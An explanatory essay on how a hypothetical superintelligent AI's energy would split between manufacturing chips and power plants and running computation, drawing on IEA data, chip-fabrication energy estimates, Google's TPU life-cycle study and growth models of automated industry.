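# Would a superintelligent AI spend most of Earth's energy on making chips and power plants, leaving little for computation?

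## What the question asks and the quantities it turns on

An AI system trying to gain computing power has to spend energy on making chips, building a power supply for them, and running the chips. The split depends mainly on how fast the system is expanding, then on how long its equipment lasts. Running the chips takes most of the energy if the system stays the same size, but making chips and power plants can take most of it if the system expands very fast, doubling its equipment in about a year. In that case, more energy goes into building power plants than into making chips, at least if the plants are solar farms like today's.

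An AI could plausibly spend most of its energy on construction for a while. Doing so indefinitely is much less plausible, because expansion on one planet has to stop eventually, and the chips and power plants already built would keep running.

"Superintelligent" here means better than the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, including designing chips and managing factories and power grids. Such a system might find more efficient ways to make things, but it would still need heat to melt silicon and electricity to switch transistors. At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None is superintelligent, and people still run the chip factories, power companies and construction firms.

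### Three claims in one question

The worry that building would crowd out computing combines three claims: that chipmaking uses a lot of energy, that building the power supply uses a lot of energy, and that little would remain for computing. Someone can accept either claim about building and still reject the claim about computing.

Chip factories use a lot of electricity, but we need to compare that with how much the finished chips use. The chips that matter most here are accelerators, which are specialised for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. An accelerator may run day and night for years, so even if it takes a great deal of energy to make, it can use far more in operation.

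The share of a power supply's energy that goes into construction depends heavily on the kind of plant. A solar farm needs nearly all of its energy at the start, to make the panels, glass and steel, and then runs on sunlight. A gas plant takes a modest amount of energy to build and then burns fuel for decades. An AI that built gas plants would use less energy on construction and a large amount on fuel, which makes it harder to state simply how much energy "building" takes.

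The claim that "little" energy would be left for computing could mean a small share or a small amount. Suppose a system with 1 gigawatt of power spends 80% of it on computing, which is 800 megawatts. It then expands to 10 gigawatts, and computing's share falls to 30%. Building now takes most of the energy, yet computing gets 3 gigawatts, nearly four times what it had before. The amount of computation also depends on how efficiently the system uses that energy. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year because of better software and hardware. That pace may not last, but while it does, a shrinking share of energy can support a growing amount of computation.

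### Energy, power and primary energy

Power is the rate of producing or using energy. A heater that draws 1 kilowatt (kW) uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy in an hour and 24 kWh in a day. Each step from kilo to mega, giga and tera multiplies the unit by a thousand. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. Reports often give world energy totals in exajoules (EJ), and 1 EJ is about 278 TWh.

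Primary energy is the energy in fuel or sunlight before any losses in turning it into electricity. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts those losses at roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels. At that rate, a power station burns about 3 kWh of coal or gas to deliver 1 kWh of electricity.

Studies of manufacturing often report primary energy, while data centres meter their electricity. Suppose making a server took 3,000 kWh of primary energy, all of it fuel burned in a power station that turns a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. The factories then received 1,000 kWh of electricity. Comparing the 3,000 kWh directly with the server's own electricity use would make manufacturing's electricity use look three times as large as it was.

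### Making, running and the two payback times

Running energy is the electricity that chips use while computing, plus the electricity used by cooling and other equipment around them. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for around 60% of electricity demand in modern data centres on average, storage for about 5% and networking for up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% in the most efficient large sites to over 30% in poorly optimised company sites.

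Manufacturing energy, which many studies call embodied energy, is all the energy used to make a piece of equipment, from raw material to delivery. It is harder to measure than running energy because no single meter records it. One method is life-cycle assessment, an inventory of the energy, emissions or materials of a product from extraction to disposal. An analyst goes through production step by step and may miss some suppliers. The other common method starts from an input-output table, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. This method includes distant suppliers, but it treats everything an industry sells as roughly alike, so it may assign a cutting-edge accelerator the manufacturing energy of an average electronic component.

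Dividing manufacturing energy by power gives a time, and two such times carry most of the argument.

The chip payback time is the energy used to manufacture a chip and its server, divided by the power they draw. It is how long they must run to use as much energy as it took to make them. As an example with invented numbers, a server that took 2,000 kWh to make and draws 2 kW has a chip payback time of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it runs for four years, it uses 35 times as much energy as it took to make.

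The power payback time is how long a power source must run to deliver as much energy as it took to build. (The technical literature calls this the energy payback time.) Suppose a solar farm took 87,600 megawatt-hours to build and delivers 10 megawatts on average. Its power payback time is 8,760 hours, or one year. Over a thirty-year life, the farm delivers thirty times the energy it took to build.

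A short chip payback time raises computing's share of the energy because chips then use a lot of energy to run compared with what it takes to make them. A short power payback time raises that share more directly, because less of the power plants' output has to go back into building.

### Stock, flow and the speed of expansion

Neither payback time alone determines how energy is split between building equipment and running computation, because both describe a single piece of equipment and an expanding AI owns a fleet. The fleet is a stock, the amount that exists at a given moment, while the new equipment built each year is a flow.

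Suppose an AI has a million accelerators and each lasts five years. Its replacement rate, the share of the stock that wears out or is retired each year, is 20%, so it must make 200,000 accelerators a year to keep the fleet the same size. To double the fleet within a year, it must make another million. Production rises about sixfold while the fleet that needs energy to run at most doubles, so faster growth puts a larger share of energy into making chips.

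The growth rate is the yearly rate at which the whole stock of chips and power supply expands. It is compounded continuously, so a growth rate of 0.69 per year means doubling every year. According to the IEA, electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, a growth rate of 0.41 per year. The agency expects that use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 0.22 per year. Writers on AI reserve the term "industrial explosion" for a more drastic case, in which physical production grows very fast once machines can build more machines without human labour.

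If the invented servers and solar farms doubled in number every year, and none wore out, making new servers would add only about 8% to the energy that the existing ones use. Building new solar farms would take about 69% of the energy that the existing farms generate. The difference comes entirely from the payback times, which are six weeks for the server and a year for the solar farm, so the argument depends on the payback times measured for real equipment.

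### From quartz to a working data centre

A chip starts as quartz, which furnaces strip of oxygen to leave crude silicon. Chemical plants refine the silicon to extreme purity. Crystal growers then melt it, draw it into a single large crystal and slice that into wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. The wafers go to a fab, a factory that turns them into finished chips by adding, patterning and etching away layer after layer of material. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that packaging plants join to the accelerator, side by side in one package. Assemblers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. Builders put up the data centre, with its racks, cooling, network switches, backup batteries and grid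 connection. The power plant has its own chain of mines, smelters, factories and construction sites, and so do the fabs and the machines inside them. Anyone making a full count of manufacturing energy has to decide how far back along these chains to go.

### How much energy people use now

"Earth's energy" could mean the energy people currently produce or everything the planet might supply, including sunlight that now falls on open ocean. Current production is the natural yardstick. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), an annual compilation by a professional body for the energy industry, puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 EJ, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW). Other estimates range from roughly 18 to 20 TW, depending on how they treat nuclear and renewable power.

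Fossil fuels made up 86% of the total. In a foreword to the review, the think tank Ember says that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, which would leave only about 6 TW of useful energy. Evans (2026), writing for the climate site Carbon Brief, notes that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts a strong focus on "useful energy" for the first time. The 19 TW figure overstates the supply an AI would have to match, because a solar-powered industry that runs on electricity could do the same work with much less.

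World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), or about 3.3 TW on average. A good part of the 19 TW of world energy use is fuel that power stations burn to produce that electricity, so electricity accounts for more than a sixth of the energy system.

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW) and about 1.7% of the world total. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption rose 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose 3%.

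In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 108 GW on average. Its November outlook is slightly higher, at about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that pledges will be met. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's forecast of total electricity use as 33,600 TWh, so data centres would use about 3% of the total under either projection.

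The range is wider for later years. The IEA's April 2025 projections for data centres in 2035 run from about 700 TWh, if AI adoption is weaker than expected and local bottlenecks delay construction, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption and supply chains both do well. Even the high case is only 4.4% of world electricity. But the agency bases these projections on the industry's near-term forecasts of server shipments. They describe a fast-growing business with human managers, customers and planning permits, so they are weak evidence about an AI that directs its own industrial expansion. If data centres' demand doubled every year from 55 GW, it would take about six years to match the world's current electricity use.

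These totals cover only the energy used to run data centres. The electricity that fabs use counts as industrial demand, and so does the energy that goes into solar glass, copper cable and transformer steel. The totals for industry don't separate these materials from the glass, copper and steel made for everything else. Data centres' share of world electricity therefore doesn't measure how much energy went into making them.

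## Five answers and the reasons given for them

There are no official figures for the energy that goes into building AI's equipment, so people argue from chip engineering or from models of economic growth. They reach five different answers about how energy would be split between building equipment and running computation.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the journalist Cade Metz that it was "fairly likely" the whole Earth would before long be "covered with data centers and power stations". Metz reports the remark in his book *Genius Makers* (2021), and the design writer David Stairs quotes the passage in full. Sutskever's reason was that a data centre running many AIs much smarter than people would be so useful that the first thing anyone would ask it to do is build another one. He did not say whether the data centres or the power stations would take more energy, or how much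 either would take to build. He was describing the Earth once it is covered, while most of the disagreement is about the period of building before then.

### Building would take most of the energy

In *Chipping Point*, a 2025 report for the campaign group Greenpeace East Asia, Katrin W., Summer J. and colleagues complain that public debate has focused on data centres and ignored the factories that supply their chips. They say a large chip factory can draw up to 100 megawatts. Some factories need their own power stations. South Korea's government has approved a gas plant of about 1 gigawatt for the memory maker SK hynix at a chip complex in Yongin, and plans another 3 gigawatts for Samsung.

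This argument can be extended to a superintelligent AI. A company that buys accelerators today plugs them into a grid that other people built, but an AI that had outgrown the grid would need to build a new gigawatt of power plants for each new gigawatt of chips. It would also need plants to power the fabs that made the chips and the smelters and glassworks that supplied the plants. The AI would have to spend the energy for all this manufacturing and construction before the new chips did any computing, and by the time they started it would already be building a larger batch.

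Hardware also goes out of date. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) argues that replacing servers every two or three years keeps data centres from ever becoming carbon neutral. An AI that kept improving its own chips might replace them even sooner, and use energy to manufacture new ones each time.

Few authors defend the full claim that making chips and power plants would take most of the energy, and Greenpeace is not among them. Its highest forecast for the energy used to make AI chips in 2030, which Greenpeace East Asia repeated in August 2026, is only about 4% of what the IEA expects data centres to use that year.

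Research on the footprint of computer hardware seems to go further. Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Carbon*, concluded that most emissions from modern mobile and data-centre equipment come from making the hardware and building the facilities. They found that construction and the supply chain caused 23 times the emissions of day-to-day operation at Facebook in 2019. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, studied 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024 and found that the carbon footprint of making a card rose as processors got larger and memory grew by around 30% a year. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that manufacturing emissions can exceed running emissions when hardware is busy and its electricity is renewable.

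But all of these results are about carbon, which is a poor guide to energy here. Gupta and colleagues show that energy use at Facebook's data centre in Prineville, Oregon, kept rising from 2013 to 2019, while the emissions from its electricity fell almost to zero because Facebook bought wind and solar power.

Suppose making a server takes a tenth as much energy as running it, but the factory uses coal power and the data centre uses wind power. If wind power emits a thirtieth as much as coal per unit of energy, the widest gap that Gupta and colleagues give, making the server causes three times the emissions of running it. Some factory emissions don't come from energy use. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the leading manufacturer of AI processors, process gases and chemicals account for nearly 30% of the emissions from making wafers.

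### Running would take most of it

The simplest argument that running chips would take more energy than making them is that a factory makes a chip once, and the chip then draws power for years. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, followed five kinds of TPU from mining to disposal. It assumed that a machine works for six years, and found that running it causes most of its lifetime emissions. Even an idle machine draws about 60% of its average power, though an AI that wanted computation would have little reason to leave its chips idle.

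David Patterson, a co-author of the Google study, tried to explain why it seems to flatly contradict Gupta and colleagues in a 2025 article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. Part of the answer is how companies account for clean power. They can buy certificates for renewable electricity generated far away or at another time of day, then report low running emissions while the local power station burns gas. Patterson also points out that Gupta and colleagues included ordinary servers and storage, which draw less power than AI machines.

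The remaining reason matters more for an expanding AI. A life-cycle assessment spreads the energy used to make a machine over the years it works, whereas company reports typically don't. Patterson considers the life-cycle method much more accurate, and for a single machine it is. But an expanding AI has to find the energy for new machines in the year it makes them. The company report is therefore the closer model of where one year's energy goes, and in a year of rapid expansion it will show a lot of manufacturing.

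The Google study also leaves out power plants, though it counts the construction of data centres. This is reasonable for Google's engineers because the company buys its electricity from a grid, but an AI on its own would have to supply the energy to build the plants.

### It depends on how fast the AI grows

Some writers start from a whole economy instead of a single machine, and treat industry as something that reproduces itself, much like a population of animals. Factories, robots and power plants can together make more factories, robots and power plants, but they can't make human workers.

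*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that AI able to do any human job would remove that limit. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, says that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that extra factories would be of little use without workers. An automated economy could put most of its output back into building.

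To estimate the speed, Binder applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to the US government's input-output tables. The method gives the fastest growth possible with existing production techniques if all output goes into expansion, which is a doubling roughly every year.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar get a similar figure from a cruder calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). US manufacturing produces about half the value of its own equipment each year, which suggests that it could double in two years. They expect AI management to cut that to about a year or less. As production methods improved, the doubling time would fall further, perhaps eventually to a few days or weeks. Their evidence for that final speed is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This is thin support, because flies and rats live on food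 that other organisms have made, while a self-reproducing industry has to smelt its own aluminium. Forethought labels the work a rough research note.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4*, another of Binder's articles, gives an example of how the growth rate affects the energy split. A solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in ten days. If all of the output goes into new panels, the fleet can grow by 10% a day, but nothing remains for computing. Growing at 5% a day would leave half the output for computing, and growing at 1% a day would leave 90%.

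On this account, building takes most of the energy when growth is close to its maximum rate, and running the chips takes most of it when growth is well below that rate. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, not the ten days assumed in the example, although Binder thinks a stripped-down design could get close to ten days.

Binder's economy differs somewhat from the one in the question. It uses computers to run its factories, and robots and chips make up only a small fraction of its output. An AI that wanted computing power for its own sake would build more fabs and fewer excavators. Binder's maximum growth rate wouldn't apply directly to that AI's economy, because chip production might be slower to scale up than steel production.

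### Chips would run short before energy did

Chipmaking capacity may limit an AI more than energy does. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that it is the main limit in the long run. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarises his argument that the supply of ASML's EUV machines will hold AI back more than power or data centres will.

The reasoning is mostly about substitutes. A developer who can't get a grid connection has other options. The IEA reports that American developers are going ahead with on-site gas generators, and many companies make solar panels and batteries. But only one company supplies the machines needed to make the finest chip patterns.

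C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, passed on a similar opinion in January 2026. According to Dolphin Research's notes on the company's earnings call, a customer of one of TSMC's customers had told TSMC that its wafers were the bottleneck and that it need not worry about the rest. That firm had started planning for power five or six years earlier. A firm that buys chips has an obvious interest in saying this to the company that makes them. Wei's own first concern about electricity was whether Taiwan would have enough for TSMC to expand.

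Suppose Patel is right and the supply of chips could grow by only 30% a year, however much energy the AI had. The AI would run every chip it could get, day and night, and construction at that pace would take a modest share of the energy. A chip shortage therefore leads to roughly the same answer as the Google engineers' argument, even if chips take more energy to make than Google's figures suggest. The exception is an AI that uses its spare energy to end the shortage by building fabs and the machines that go inside them.

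Both chips and power are in short supply at present. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, but it also reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and that grid connections are slow. The description of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dylan Patel* lists three bottlenecks, in the order logic chips, memory chips and power. Readers of Binder's *AI industrial takeoff part 1* raised the same objection about chip factories, and Binder, though sceptical, has since acknowledged that long supply chains could make chips a tighter limit than energy.

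### Silicon would need too much energy to think at all

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, thought the question would never come up. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, argued that chips are so much less efficient than brains that no power supply could run a superintelligence built from them. Their estimate multiplies four numbers:

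*power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of chips × number of brains to outdo × margin of superiority*

A human brain uses about 12 watts. To estimate how much less efficient chips are, Stiefel and Coggan used the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate a circuit of 10 million neurons. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons and would need 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain and would need 2.7 gigawatts, which they put at 900 million times what a real one uses.

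The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, taking more than eight hours to simulate one second of the circuit's activity. Multiplying by 30,000 to correct for this gave an inefficiency factor of 27 trillion.

The estimate uses a margin of 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With that margin, outdoing a single person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 50 times all the power people now produce. Outdoing all 8 billion people combined would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, some 40 million times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

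Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, not 900 million, so both results are four times too high. That hardly matters with numbers of this size. More importantly, they concede that a machine that copied the brain's function without its biological detail might be a thousand times more efficient. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it, but it would bring their figure for outdoing one person down to just under 1 terawatt, which is less than the article's own yardstick, the 1.2 terawatts of generating capacity in the United States.

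The main weakness is the assumption that equal intelligence takes an equal amount of computation, whatever method a machine uses. Stiefel and Coggan compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the comparison counts against them, because they measured the work of simulating the ox rather than the work of pulling the cart. A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers with a tiny fraction of the energy needed to simulate in detail a person doing the same sum, and thermodynamics doesn't rule out similar shortcuts for harder thinking.

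Stiefel and Coggan wrote in 2023 that no clever code would produce the output of a human brain. AI systems have since produced a good deal of it. According to Binder, by August 2026 models were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of the power needed to outdo one brain is more than 17,000 times the 55 gigawatts that all the world's data centres averaged in 2025, including those that handle email, banking and video. None of these models is a superintelligence, and Stiefel and Coggan had set aside earlier successes such as chess as too narrow to count, but it is hard to dismiss work on open problems in mathematics for the same reason.

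Another point against their estimate is the tenfold yearly fall in energy per task that the IEA reports. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same time. The agency calculates that using AI to answer every conventional internet search with such a query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds. A 1-kilowatt oven uses about as much energy in that time as a 12-watt brain uses in 14 minutes.

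Even with these efficiency gains, a superintelligence could still need a lot of energy. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text generation, and that these uses are spreading. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a move to tasks that use a thousand times more energy would cancel out three years of improvement. Epoch AI finds that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year despite the gains.

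Better software doesn't much change how energy is split between building and running, either. If it lets a chip do ten times as many tasks on the same electricity, the chip still took just as much energy to make, and it uses just as much to run if it stays busy.

### Where the answers part

| Answer | Who argues for it | What it implies for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Building dominates | In part, Greenpeace East Asia, Gupta and colleagues and Morand and colleagues; few defend the full claim | Little energy left for computing |
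| Running dominates | Schneider and colleagues; Patterson, writing for SIGARCH | Most energy goes to computing |
| Growth decides | Binder; Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought | Mostly building near the maximum growth rate, mostly computing well below it |
| Chip factories are the limit | Patel, as summarised by Kandek; a customer quoted by TSMC's chairman in notes by Dolphin Research | Mostly computing, unless the AI spends heavily on new fabs |
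| Silicon is too inefficient | Stiefel and Coggan | No superintelligence, so no split |

Better measurements of manufacturing energy would resolve some of this disagreement. In a fleet that isn't growing, making chips can take more energy than running them only if a server takes more energy to make than it uses in its working life. We can't tell from the carbon studies whether this is so, because the stage that uses less energy can emit more carbon if its electricity comes from a dirtier grid.

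The energy payback time of the power supply gets much less attention, and it could easily matter more. If an AI doubled its solar farms every year, cutting their payback time from a year to ten days would reduce the share of their output that goes into building new farms from 69% to about 2%. But the AI could use the energy saved to grow faster instead of computing more.

Binder, Davidson and Hadshar disagree most with Patel about how fast automated industry could grow. They think it could start out doubling about once a year and then speed up. Patel's argument suggests that the supply of chips would grow more slowly than that, however fast the production of steel and solar panels grew. Both could be right for a time if an AI had plenty of factories and power plants before it had enough fabs.

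They also disagree about what sets the limit. Stiefel and Coggan think the energy needed for thinking rules out a superintelligence from the start. Patel thinks the limit is the machines that make chips, which an AI might eventually learn to build for itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to set the limit on Earth. When they estimate how many robots the planet could support, they assume that 5% of the sunlight reaching it goes to running the robots, and they set aside no energy for building more.

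## The energy to make an AI chip compared with the energy to run it

Nvidia's H100, one of the main AI accelerators of 2023 and 2024, takes about 200 kWh of electricity to fabricate, including the memory beside the processor. Running at its full rated power, it uses that much in 12 days. Including the rest of the server and the work of all the suppliers makes the running time needed to match the manufacturing energy longer, but even the longest estimates are under a year. So an AI could spend most of its energy on making chips only if it added them extremely fast or discarded them within months.

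### Silicon and the fab

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick, so it weighs only about 130 grams. This limits the energy needed to make the blank wafer. Suppose that refining the silicon, growing the crystal and slicing it took 2,000 kWh per kilogram of finished wafer, more than a hundred times the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. Each wafer would then take about 260 kWh to make before it reached the fab.

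The fab then uses several times as much. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, the technical companion to *Chipping Point*, takes its figures from work that Garcia Bardon and colleagues presented in 2020. The figures cover both the tools that process the wafer and supporting equipment, such as cooling systems and vacuum pumps. Process generations are named in nanometres (nm), and newer ones have smaller numbers.

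| Process generation | Electricity per cm² of wafer (kWh) | Electricity per 300 mm wafer (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.94 | 670 |
| 10 nm | 1.47 | 1,040 |
| 7 nm, with EUV | 2.10 | 1,480 |
| 5 nm | 2.87 | 2,030 |
| 3 nm | 3.27 | 2,310 |

Making a 3 nm wafer takes about three and a half times as much electricity as making a 28 nm wafer. W. and colleagues attribute the trend to more complex manufacturing with more repeated steps. EUV lithography doesn't explain all of the increase, since an 8 nm process that uses it takes only 12% more electricity than the 10 nm process. Still, EUV machines use enough power that TSMC started a programme in 2025 to reduce the energy used by its own. The figures don't separate the EUV machines from the other tools, or show how much electricity goes into keeping clean-room air free of dust.

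A process also gets more efficient as the fab gains experience with it. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, the energy efficiency of its 3 nm process was 50% higher in the second year of volume production, and the company aims to double the efficiency of each process within five years. An AI that switched to a new process every year would miss most of that improvement.

### From wafer to chip

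The H100's processor is a single 814 mm² die, a rectangle of silicon cut from the wafer. Processing that much silicon takes 23 kWh at the 5 nm rate.

Each working die takes much more energy than that, because much of the wafer is wasted. A round wafer has room for only 57 of these rectangular dies, which raises each one's share of the wafer's energy to 36 kWh. Greenpeace assumes one defect for every ten square centimetres, and at that rate only 46% of dies this large work. The wafer's 2,030 kWh therefore produces about 26 working dies, at 77 kWh each.

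Smaller dies waste less silicon. AMD's MI300X accelerator combines eight small computing dies with four larger ones that handle input and output. Of the dies manufactured, 89% of the small ones work, compared with 69% of the larger ones. The MI300X contains about three times as much processor silicon as the H100, but making that silicon takes only about 1.6 times as much electricity.

The figure for the H100 may be too high, because chip companies often sell imperfect dies with the faulty parts switched off. An AI could also cut the energy needed to make each processor well below 77 kWh, without changing anything in the fab, by building accelerators from small dies or designing large ones to tolerate more faults.

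### Memory, packaging and the server

The memory takes more energy to make than the processor. An H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with eight memory dies on top of a base die. A wafer holds 476 memory dies, and about 381 of them survive fabrication and stacking. At the rate for a 10 nm process, the memory dies for one H100 take 110 kWh and the base dies another 14 kWh. Greenpeace assumes that memory takes as much electricity per square centimetre as processors of a similar generation, and doesn't count the electricity for stacking.

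The same method gives the fabrication energy of the other main accelerators of 2023 and 2024. Their rated powers come from de Vries-Gao's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*.

| Accelerator | Fabrication, processor and memory (kWh) | Rated power (W) | Days at rated power to use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 150 | 400 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 201 | 700 | 12 |
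| Nvidia H200 | 226 | 700 | 13 |
| Nvidia B100/B200 | 388 | 700–1,000 | 16–23 |
| AMD MI300X | 321 | 750 | 18 |

Accelerators seldom draw their rated power all the time. De Vries-Gao assumes they draw 65% of it on average, which would lengthen the H100's 12 days to 18. Schneider and colleagues found that the rated power of Google's TPUs was two to six times their average draw. If an H100 averaged a sixth of its rated power, the 12 days would become ten weeks. An AI that kept its chips busy would come closer to the 12 days.

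These figures also leave out several steps. One is making the interposer, a slab of silicon that sits under the processor and memory and wires them together. One wafer yields about 29 interposers for chips of the H100's generation. Even if an interposer wafer took as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer full of transistors, the interposer would add only 23 kWh to each accelerator. Another omitted step is producing the raw silicon. An H100 uses about 0.16 of a wafer in all, so the assumed 260 kWh per wafer for raw silicon would add about 40 kWh.

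The best evidence for the board around the chips is a carbon footprint that Nvidia published in 2025 for its HGX H100, which holds eight of these accelerators. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *More than Carbon*. Making the board emits the equivalent of 1,312 kg of carbon dioxide, or 164 kg per accelerator. High-bandwidth memory accounts for 42% of this, other chips for 25%, cooling parts for 18% and assembly for 8.6%.

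Nvidia's percentages give a rough check on the 200 kWh estimate. At the average emissions of South Korea's grid, the electricity to make an H100's memory would cause about 53 kg of emissions. At Taiwan's average, the electricity to make the processor would cause 38 kg. Nvidia's percentages imply 69 kg for the memory and 41 kg for the processor. These figures should be higher because they also cover materials, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

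The accelerators also need a host, an ordinary server with its own processors and memory. In the TPU v5e machine, making the host causes more emissions than making either of the two trays, which hold four TPUs each.

### A check against TSMC's electricity use

TSMC used 5.78 TWh of renewable electricity in 2025, which was 20.1% of its total electricity use. The total was therefore about 28.8 TWh, an average of 3.3 gigawatts. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 300 mm wafers that year, so it used about 1,900 kWh per wafer.

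That average is surprisingly high, because it is close to the 5 nm figure in the fab table even though TSMC also runs older processes that should need half as much energy or less. If a third of its wafers came from the newest processes and the rest took 900 kWh each, the advanced wafers would have to average nearly 4,000 kWh, about twice the figure Greenpeace uses for the H100. Some of the difference must come from offices, research, packaging and fabs that are still starting up. An AI would have to power most of these too, so the 200 kWh figure for an H100 could plausibly be too low by a factor of two.

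Renewables supplied all of the electricity at TSMC's overseas sites, 11.4% at its Taiwanese fabs, and 20.1% across the company. These percentages are consistent only if Taiwan accounts for about 26 TWh of TSMC's total electricity use. Power stations in Taiwan generated 282 TWh in 2023, so TSMC uses roughly 9% of the island's electricity.

Only part of this energy is for AI. TSMC makes many kinds of chips for 534 customers. Smartphones brought in 29% of its 2025 revenue, and the 58% from "high performance computing" includes ordinary server processors and network chips as well as accelerators. Greenpeace estimates that making the processors for Nvidia's and AMD's main AI chips used 376 GWh in Taiwan in 2024. That is about 1.5% of what TSMC used there in 2025, but it excludes the chips TSMC makes for Google and other companies that design their own.

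The fab's electricity is also only part of the energy that goes into a chip. Electricity caused 23% of the emissions that TSMC reported for 2025, and gases from its processes caused 4%. The other 73% came from its wider value chain, including raw materials, new equipment and transport. If all those emissions came from energy use, with the same emissions per unit of energy as the fab's electricity, a wafer would take about four times as much energy as the fab uses to make it, and the H100's 12 days would become seven weeks. This estimate is rough at best, because the 73% includes staff commuting and the machines that TSMC bought to expand, although an expanding AI would also need those machines.

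### Google's five TPUs

The Google study covers the whole server and uses measured power, while most others use rated power. Schneider and colleagues listed every part in each machine, taking some trays apart to fill gaps. For the chips they used a "virtual fab", a computer model from the Belgian research centre imec. They entered the size of each die, the yield, the share of process gases that the fab destroys and the electricity mix of the country where the chip is made. Suppliers and industry databases provided the figures for other parts.

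The study measured running energy using readings taken every five minutes from the machines' power supplies across Google's whole fleet. It averaged the readings over a representative month and added 10% for cooling and other overheads. It left out racks, network equipment and separate storage.

The table gives their results for each TPU chip, including its share of the host. The running emissions are based on the average for the grids where Google operates and don't account for any clean power the company buys.

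| TPU | Average power per chip, with host (W) | Emissions from making (kg) | Emissions from running for six years (kg) | Payback time in carbon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 148 | 386 | 3,137 | 0.74 |
| v5e | 146 | 402 | 3,104 | 0.78 |
| v6e | 272 | 692 | 5,759 | 0.72 |
| v4 | 292 | 693 | 6,187 | 0.67 |
| v5p | 544 | 1,101 | 11,532 | 0.57 |

The last column divides the emissions from making a chip by one year's emissions from running it. Running a v5p emits 1,922 kg a year, so it takes 0.57 years to match the 1,101 kg from making it. This ratio doesn't depend on how long the machine lasts, so the assumed six-year life affects only the lifetime totals.

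The emissions from making each chip include 59 to 218 kg for its share of the data-centre building. Without the building, the payback times fall to between 0.46 and 0.66 years. Transport accounts for about a sixth of the remaining emissions for the v5e, because Google flies its chips and circuit boards across the Pacific. An AI that put its data centres beside its fabs could avoid most of the transport emissions.

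### Why carbon is an imperfect stand-in for energy

Schneider and colleagues report manufacturing emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide, which can't be converted exactly to kilowatt-hours. Process gases add to the carbon footprint without a corresponding use of energy.

Most chips are also made in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, where a kilowatt-hour of electricity causes 430 to 490 grams of emissions. The average for Google's data centres in 2023 was 366 grams. Because of this difference, estimates based on emissions make a chip seem to take longer to use as much energy as went into making it.

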